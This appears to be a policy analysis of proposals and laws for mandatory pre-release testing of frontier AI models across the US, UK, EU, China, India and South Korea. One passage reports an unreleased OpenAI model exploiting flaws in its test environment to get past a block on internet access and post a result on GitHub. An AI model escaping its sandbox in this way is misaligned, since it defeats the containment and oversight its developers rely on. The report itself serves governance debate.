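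Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a new majority could enact a testing mandate only with many Republican votes or Trump's agreement. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks this could produce a compromise, because he believes members of the new Congress want heavy-handed rules but only a light law could survive a veto. If he is right, a law requiring audits and published frameworks is more likely to pass than one requiring approval of each model. An emergency power like the one in Section 8 might also appeal to the administration, which has already used export law to the same end, though it might object to the limits attached to that power.

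In a chamber that Democrats control, their committee chairs can conduct oversight through hearings and subpoenas, which don't need the president's signature. They could demand the unpublished August framework and ask what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Test required | Power to block a model | Built on an existing voluntary programme? | Status |
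|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Yes, as a condition of the licence | An oversight body could withhold the licence | No | Outline only |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Yes, by the developer | A court, if the attorney general sued | No | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Yes, by the Energy Department | Only against a developer that had not taken part | No | Still in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
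| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Audits required; government tests voluntary | None in the frontier model provisions | Yes, CAISI, whose tests stay voluntary | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Outside audits, but no government test | Commerce Secretary, for 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | No | Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident, with no time limit | No | Introduced in July 2026 |
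| California SB 53 | No government test | None before release | No | Law since 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | No government test | None before release | No | Signed in December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audits, but no government test | None before release | No | Passed by the legislature; awaiting signature in June 2026 |
| New York testing centre | None under the RAISE Act | None under the RAISE Act | Not established | Announced in November 2026 |

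## Why did AI companies propose making testing mandatory?

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw licences from developers that broke its safety rules. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published more detailed plans. All three wanted mandatory testing of the strongest models, but they disagreed about whether a bad result should stop a release.

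The companies mainly argued that voluntary precautions fail if one competitor ignores them. David Sacks and other critics suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. That suspicion fits some of the plans better than others, because the plans differ in whom they cover and who would pay.

### Anthropic's power to block or reverse a release

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the United States regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. An outside organisation would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government had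 authorised and inspected. If the assessment pointed to unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

Amodei said he had not asked for mandatory testing earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. He thought a strict law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. He later decided that disclosure was no longer enough because of what Mythos could do, not because of how CAISI's voluntary tests had gone.

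Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes a framework the company published with the essay, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules would apply only if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ in the main bills in Congress, so it would cover more models, but the financial test would exempt most companies. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

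The summary proposes slightly weaker rules than the essay. Developers would test their own models, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of those tests. An evaluator that only reviews the developer's work could miss a danger the developer never looked for. The summary also suggests that policymakers could begin with a "lighter-touch approach" and tighten it as models improve.

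The comparison with the FAA implies an approval requirement, because an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it. But the government could also have the power to block a model while leaving the developer free to release it unless officials act in time. That would be much easier on developers, because slow or undecided officials wouldn't hold up a release.

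Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's essay on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The government used something close to the power Amodei had proposed, but without the protections he wanted against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His plan came too early to be a response to the export controls, but Anthropic had been dealing with White House objections to wider access to Mythos since April and may already have wanted clearer rules.

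### A power to stop training

By November Amodei wanted officials to be able to stop a model before its developer had finished it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt to AI development but argues that companies need to slow down enough to do it safely. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to assess the risks of a frontier model each time they begin training one or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

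A test just before release can come too late, because a model may do damage while only its developer is using it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had instructions to post a result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, although its test environment blocked internet access. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in the environment, then posted the result. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards.

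Amodei asked that decisions to block a model follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had good reason to want this because in June it had to negotiate privately for the return of its models.

He also proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human involvement. A company that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it to develop a successor until 30 April, or 30 May under the longer wait, though it might still be able to sell the model in the meantime. This part of the plan is not a licence, because the wait would end without any official's consent.

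Another part of Amodei's proposal comes much closer to licensing. He wants to limit how fast AI abilities advance across the industry, preferably by blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of an investor's newsletter, calls the result "something close to a license to train". That seems fair, because an agency could stop a developer from training a model even without the imminent catastrophic risk that the FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires.

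Anthropic has adopted a milder version for itself. It waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei says he also wants a law because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. This could explain why Anthropic waits 14 days rather than 60 to 90, since a company that waited three months while its competitors did not would probably fall behind. Anthropic may also be less willing to follow a strict rule than to recommend one.

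Other developers called for restraint on the same day, 30 November, but not all of them wanted the government to have a veto. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and said developers should prove their safeguards before passing each limit. According to Parekh, they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals.

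### Hassabis's plan to start with volunteers

In July Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The stockbrokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. The leading AI developers would fund the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. It would decide which models counted as frontier models and test them, working with government laboratories on matters of national security.

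Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. The June order sets a similar period, but as a maximum. Once the new body's evaluations had proved effective, review could become mandatory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States.

Hassabis's proposal is the clearest case of a voluntary test meant to lead to a compulsory one, because it includes the compulsory stage. Sacks had to predict in May what a later administration might do with a voluntary review. Under Hassabis's proposal, a developer that liked only the voluntary stage would know from the start that its cooperation was meant to lead to mandatory testing.

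Hassabis's plan would make the review compulsory only if the voluntary stage worked well, so developers that wanted to avoid a mandate would benefit if that stage went badly. Ball and Frazier, by contrast, argue that a successful voluntary test makes a compulsory one less necessary.

Someone would have to decide when the tests were reliable enough to become mandatory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs research at the safety organisation LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" to the mandatory stage. Without one, developers could keep arguing that the tests were immature, or a government could abruptly declare them good enough after an attack. If models had to pass the review, rather than only undergo it, the mandatory stage would be an approval requirement run by a private body.

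Sacks said the idea had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. He had warned that a voluntary review might become mandatory, so this is surprising, and it suggests that he objected less to compulsory testing than to government testing. But a private body can't force a developer to submit to its review. Congress gave the SEC authority to delegate powers to self-regulators like FINRA, but that authority is for securities markets, so doing the same for AI models would probably take a new law.

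Kahn reports that others also supported the plan, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was considering. The commitments that six companies made in September rely instead on auditors that each company hires.

FINRA's record suggests that it can be too lenient with the firms it oversees. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms, although by SLCG's count at least 13 seemed to deserve it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. An AI body that depended on a few very large developers for its money might be just as lenient with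 them.

### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), announced on 3 June, the day after Trump signed his order, proposes mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. A law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

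Testing would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI lists the existing voluntary evaluations among the "building blocks" for its plan. The plan would keep CAISI as the tester but remove the developer's right to refuse, which none of the main bills in Congress would do. This is good evidence that a voluntary programme can make a compulsory one easier to design. It is weaker evidence for Sacks's prediction, because the proposal came from a company that CAISI already tests, not from officials who wanted more power.

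OpenAI separately recommends that federal agencies ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems have undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This would put pressure on developers not covered by the mandate, including foreign ones.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines the plan provision by provision. Khan thinks the test would be closer to advisory than mandatory, since CAISI could not block a model it considered dangerous. Publishing its findings could damage a developer's reputation, and the developer could be sued if the model did harm. She thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor a lawsuit could undo. The deadline would weaken the test most when CAISI is busy, so she would rather give CAISI a short extension.

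Khan also sees a legitimate reason for leaving out the veto, since without one no single official could censor a release. The deadline would similarly prevent officials who disliked a company from holding up its model by never finishing the test.

Under the blueprint, federal rules would replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI would then not have to comply with several sets of rules, which gives it a commercial reason to want a federal law even if that law requires a test. Khan warns that Congress could override state laws years before CAISI could carry out its role, leaving neither state nor federal rules in force. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework.

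| Plan | Which models | Who tests | Could a bad result stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (June) | The most capable; threshold not set | CAISI | No |
| Anthropic (June) | Above 10²⁵ operations, from companies above a revenue or spending threshold | The developer and independent evaluators; Amodei's essay also allows a government agency | Yes, the government could block or reverse a release |
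| Hassabis (July) | Those the new body classed as frontier models | A standards body funded by developers | Not in the voluntary stage; later, no US distribution without the review |
| Amodei (November) | Frontier models, including those used only internally | Government agencies or organisations they license | Yes, the government could block training, internal use or release |

### The charge of regulatory capture

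Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell one family of models. He thought the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

Sacks had made a related charge in September, when Amodei first called for a slower pace and Altman agreed. According to Constantin, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability.

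Sacks treats the danger of capture as a reason not to have an approval process. Some critics on the left were just as suspicious of the companies, but concluded that somebody else should write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse, and thinks a race among unregulated companies would produce the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

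### Which companies would bear the cost

Sacks is right that fixed costs generally burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators, security and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, one with $500 million would spend 4%, and one with $50 million would spend 40% and might give up.

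Under Anthropic's framework, however, the smallest company would pay nothing unless it also spent more than $1 billion on research and development. A newcomer with no revenue and $1.1 billion in research spending would be covered, but $20 million is less than 2% of that budget. The rule would probably be hardest on companies that had just passed $500 million in revenue, because they would take on every obligation at once while competing with firms many times their size.

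Almost all the small custom models that worried Sacks would fall below these thresholds, so his objection doesn't fit the June framework well. It would be stronger against a law that regulated models by what they can do and didn't exempt small developers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. The exemption therefore answers the charge of capture but leaves a safety gap. If Congress later closed that gap, Sacks's objection would apply again.

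Some bills exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute that this protects them, according to Rozenshtein and colleagues. They recommend paying less attention to the text of any one bill than to what developers experience. For example, a large customer or investor might expect a small developer to meet the same standards as Anthropic, even if the law did not require it.

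OpenAI's plan is harder to assess because it leaves open the threshold and who would pay for the tests. Khan describes the evaluation and audits as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the leading developers. If the government paid for the tests and finished them on time, the burden could be small. The right to release a model if the tests weren't finished by the deadline would also help a start-up that couldn't survive a long delay.

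Hassabis's plan could put foreign rivals at a disadvantage, because a mandatory review would also cover them if they wanted American users. In the same month, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A body funded by American developers could then influence whether one of their strongest competitors reached the American market. Its fees would also affect American newcomers, since charging every company the same amount, rather than a share of revenue, would favour the largest ones.

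Which companies Amodei's waiting period would hold back depends on how a law defined a much stronger model. If the law compared a new model with the best one already in use, the leading company would have to wait while others caught up, which would be odd for Anthropic to request if it wanted to protect its lead. If the law compared a new model with the developer's own previous one, every company would have to wait after each big improvement, and the leader would find it easier to stay ahead.

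Large companies could also shape the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measuring how far AI is automating its own improvement, which there is no agreed way to do. CAISI would write the standard, but it would depend partly on data and expertise from the companies it was measuring. Khan thinks this would give companies more lasting influence than the law would, because the benchmark determines what counts as dangerous. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks the government could do the testing itself instead of certifying private assessors paid by the developers.

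### How the companies answered

In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. He replied that the company had tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit, a claim about motives that outsiders can't check. In November he added that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies, including his own, as a complete solution.

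The text of the plans better answers some of the charges. Parekh reports that Amodei does not want compliance with the rules to shield companies from lawsuits, and OpenAI also opposes a blanket exemption from liability. The tests would therefore add to product liability, not replace it as Sacks had feared. The fines Anthropic proposes are also based on revenue, so a violation would cost a large company more than a small one.

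OpenAI wrote that its framework should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", and that the test should apply only to the most capable systems. Khan calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered", because it depends on a threshold that OpenAI left for others to set.

Amodei's argument about defection is the best reply to Sacks's advice that the companies simply slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI could agree to wait, but their agreement would not bind Moonshot, Meta or a company that doesn't exist yet. An agreement between competitors to hold back products may also break antitrust law. A statute would bind every covered developer in the American market, though it could not stop a foreign company from training a model in its own country. To address this, Amodei would combine the rules with stricter controls on selling chips to China, which would also hold back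 Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

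## Has any other country moved from voluntary testing to required approval?

No other country is known to have moved from voluntary government testing to requiring developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Britain's Labour government planned to make testing compulsory but never introduced the bill, and on 6 December 2026 its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea. China in effect requires companies to get consent before offering a chatbot to the public, but it never had a voluntary stage.

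This is only modest evidence against the slippery-slope argument, because few countries started with voluntary testing. Outside the United States, only Britain has a long record of testing unreleased frontier models by agreement with their developers. Other governments either passed laws before they had a testing programme or set up small institutes with little access to these models.

### Britain's plan to make testing compulsory

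British testing grew out of an agreement at Bletchley Park, where the government held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. The agreement had no legal force. China signed the summit's general declaration but did not join the statement on testing.

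Labour promised in its manifesto for the 2024 election "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, but did not name a bill. In November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a coming bill would give the voluntary testing agreements legal force and make UK AISI more independent of ministers. The Guardian later reported that the government had originally planned a short bill requiring companies to hand over their models for the institute to test.

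That plan closely matches the first route from voluntary to required testing, in which a government keeps the testers and removes the right to refuse. Labour might have wanted binding rules even if UK AISI had never tested a model, but Kyle took the content of his version from the existing agreements. It would have made testing mandatory without introducing licensing, since nothing in the reported plan let the institute stop a release.

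Ministers then delayed the bill, reportedly in part to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June 2025 they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. A month later, a House of Commons committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

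### Why Reynolds rejected a legal duty

Reynolds told the BBC that Britain could lose access to AI models if it legally required testing before release. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that he called such a requirement counter-productive and thought no country could impose one alone. He also said that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that he noted that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

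The British public might get new models late or not at all, and UK AISI might lose its chance to examine them early. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could cause the institute to lose its early access to American tools.

Britain recently came close to losing that early access, though it had not passed any law. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that Britain had worked with developers and the US government to keep its access. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's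 Gemini 4 Argon.

The episode supports Reynolds in one respect. If Washington again asked developers not to share their models, a British law would force them to defy one of the two governments or leave the British market, and most would probably not defy their own government. But the episode also shows that a voluntary agreement guarantees little, since Britain's testers could lose access because of another country's decision even when the developers were willing to cooperate.

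For the other kind of access, suppose a developer earns $10 million a day from a new model, including $400,000 from Britain, and a British law requires a 14-day test before release. Delaying the release everywhere would cost the developer $140 million, while delaying it only in Britain would cost $5.6 million. The developer would almost certainly release the model elsewhere first and in Britain after the test.

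Late access therefore seems more likely than the permanent loss Reynolds described, unless the law were much more burdensome than a two-week test. But a delay could still be harmful, because British banks and hospitals would be without the model while attackers in other countries could use it against them. The test would also no longer come before release in any useful sense, because the model would already be on sale in the United States. This is a good reason to doubt that one medium-sized country can run a compulsory test alone, but it applies much less to the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

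*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Smith treats this as proof that regulation is already delaying British access. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so something else must have caused its 7%, perhaps data protection rules or a company's commercial priorities. The EU does have such a law, the AI Act, which may explain some of the difference between the two figures, but the EU also has other digital laws that Britain lacks.

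### The case for a duty

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to a different conclusion from Reynolds. *Guardrails for growth*, which it published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British policy, including no legal powers to access models, a lack of safety evidence before release, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee praised UK AISI but stressed that it is not a regulator. It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about safety.

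The committee thought decisions about acceptable risks should rest with a government answerable to Parliament. It also acknowledged the difficulty Reynolds raised, because American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does have that legal power, but it is less useful if developers respond by delaying sales in Britain.

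The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had called for pre-release testing. Speaking at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testers, in the words of Lin's *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (2026). She explained that "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026).

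This is true of open-weight models, which people can copy and keep, but not quite true of a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the American order in June, though withdrawing a model cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

Metreweli and Reynolds disagreed less than one would think from the headlines. Metreweli wanted testing to become the norm, but according to the reports she was asking developers to take part, not proposing a statute. Reynolds objected to making the tests a legal duty, but not to the tests themselves. They differ mainly on how urgent it is to get every developer to take part, and Metreweli's request doesn't cover what happens if a developer refuses.

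Britain's voluntary programme made a mandate both easier and riskier for the government to impose. It gave Labour a ready-made test to write into law, as Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism would predict. But it also gave Britain privileged access that a law might endanger, and by 2026 ministers cared more about keeping that access than about legislating.

### New powers in Britain's cyber security bill

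While Reynolds opposed a testing law, the government was seeking other powers over AI through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords also wanted emergency powers, such as a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. These ideas would let officials stop a system but would not require it to pass a test before release.

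Narayan had begun to emphasise defences over testing. He told Fortune in September that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). In his October statement he described two pilots that had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. He said the government was also considering how the cyber bill could deal with AI incidents and near misses.

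On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again. The government would then consult industry and make secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers set under an Act.

Smith gives a much more worrying account of the same clause. She writes that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. She also complains that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine the clause, on 26 October.

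Smith opposes the clause, but she identifies a real way compulsory testing could come about. If the powers are as broad as she describes, a later minister could order tests without a new Act of Parliament. The consultation matters because the detailed rules would decide whether testers could demand a model before release or only after an essential service had begun to use it. By her description, a developer becomes a critical supplier through the use of its model, which usually happens after release. The power would therefore be a poor basis for approving models in advance, though an order to test could still be compulsory.

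Voluntary testing probably did not lead to this clause. The government justified the clause by citing cyber attacks and AI agents that act beyond their instructions. UK AISI may have strengthened those worries when it reported that two OpenAI tools had completed its hardest hacking test in five hours. But incidents outside the laboratory gave ministers plenty of other reasons to act.

### The European Union: duties without consent

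The EU requires developers to test their strongest models but does not require them to get approval before release. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission can add other models with similarly powerful abilities to the group.

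Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect for new models in August 2025.

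A developer that learns on 1 March that a model will pass the threshold must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it has met its other duties, it can release the model at any time without waiting for a reply. The Act sets no approval period and does not require the Commission's consent.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. The office can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer cannot lawfully refuse this evaluation, but it is not a routine step before release.

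Article 93 goes further and allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are "requests" in the article's wording, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million.

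This is closer to a recall power than to licensing, and the Commission needs grounds to use it. But the notice can be due before training is finished, so the AI Office could raise concerns before release, and a developer might decide to wait until it had answered them. If that happened regularly, it could become de facto licensing, though the Act does not require developers to wait.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that gives developers one way to meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under that chapter, the developer itself decides whether to go ahead, as it would have under California's vetoed SB 1047, and does so only if it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, but in some circumstances the full report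 can arrive up to 15 working days after release, so it can hardly serve as an application for approval.

Some AI products need an outside assessment before they can be sold in the EU. The EU's AI Act requires checks on "high-risk" systems, such as certain medical devices and systems that identify people by their physical features. Developers can do many of these checks themselves, while approved private bodies do others. The rules depend mainly on what a system is for, so they do not create a general approval requirement for frontier models. For example, a developer could release a chatbot model without an outside assessment, while a company that built the model into a medical device could have to get the device assessed.

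The European duties did not grow out of voluntary government testing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. Parliament and the member states added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations that ended in December 2023, before the AI Office existed. Afterwards, the Commission invited companies to sign a voluntary "AI Pact" and follow parts of the new law before they had to. Those companies knew their promises would become duties, because the law had already passed.

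### China: approval under the name of filing

Chinese law has required checks on public chatbots since August 2023. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* applies to services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", in the translation Carvao uses. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators read the phrases broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

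Formally, filing is not a licence. Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain any administrative licence that another law calls for, which would be odd if the filing were already one. The final text is also less strict than the April 2023 draft, which would have required companies to submit their assessments before offering a product to the public.

In practice, companies wait for regulators to accept the filing. A company first tests its own service, then sends a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, along with materials such as its list of blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and can test the service itself, then passes the case to the national regulator. If the national regulator accepts the filing, the company gets a number it must display to users. A company that builds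 an app on someone else's approved model usually goes through a simpler local registration.

The tests have pass marks, set out in a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It tells a company to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and try at least 1,000 of them on its model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

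China can set pass marks more easily than CAISI could because it tests mainly for forbidden content. The document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. An examiner can decide whether an answer breaks a censorship rule, but hacking tests have no agreed pass mark. The Chinese filing tests might therefore clear a model that was extremely good at hacking and reject a harmless one that discussed a censored historical event.

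Baidu's experience is good evidence that the filing works as approval. The company introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but at first restricted access. It opened the service to everyone once regulators had cleared it, on 31 August, just over two weeks after the new rules took effect. Several other Chinese developers opened their chatbots to the public the same day, and it is unlikely that they all waited for reasons of their own. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services, so it was willing to let many products through.

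China therefore clearly requires approval in practice, but its history does not support the fear that voluntary testing leads to such a requirement. The government already required security assessments for some online services in 2018, and it added algorithm filing in 2022. State testing of chatbots was never voluntary for developers. Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but that was more than a year after the filing rules took effect.

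Carvao sees a similarity between Chinese and American testing because both governments want to examine models early, in case enforcement after release comes too late. He also points out that China's system is tied to censorship and state supervision, while the American agreements focus on security. The two systems also differ in what happens when a company refuses, which matters more for the question of licensing than their shared purpose.

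### India: two weeks of required permission

India told companies to get permission before releasing some AI models and dropped the demand two weeks later. On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms in an advisory that they needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. They also had to label such models as possibly unreliable and report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

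The advisory followed a political row over an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It set out no test, threshold or procedure for getting permission. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so the wording could have covered nearly all of them. Developers and investors complained that it would cripple Indian start-ups. Within days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in the department, said it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, though the text contained no such exemption.

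A new advisory on 15 March replaced the first and removed the permission requirement. Platforms could now offer an unreliable model as long as they labelled its output as possibly unreliable. The first advisory's legal force had been doubtful because the ministry based it on platforms' existing duties of care under India's information technology rules, which did not mention a power to approve AI models.

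Voluntary testing played no part in this. India did not announce its AI safety institute until January 2025, ten months later. In its AI guidelines of November 2025, the government again preferred voluntary measures and existing laws to a new AI statute. The advisory still shows that officials can announce a permission requirement overnight with no testing programme to build on. Its quick withdrawal also suggests that a requirement with no workable procedure is hard to keep.

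### South Korea, Japan and newer laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to have a process for responding to accidents. The government defines these systems mainly by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the law does not require them to wait for a reply before release.

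The Act also encourages developers of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or hiring, to seek certification before release, but they can sell the systems without it. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. Such a fine would matter much less to a frontier developer than the bad publicity.

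Voluntary commitments came before the law in South Korea, but there is little sign that they led to it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, and the country opened its AI Safety Institute that November. The National Assembly passed the Act only a month later. An earlier AI bill had cleared a parliamentary subcommittee in February 2023, before any of these commitments.

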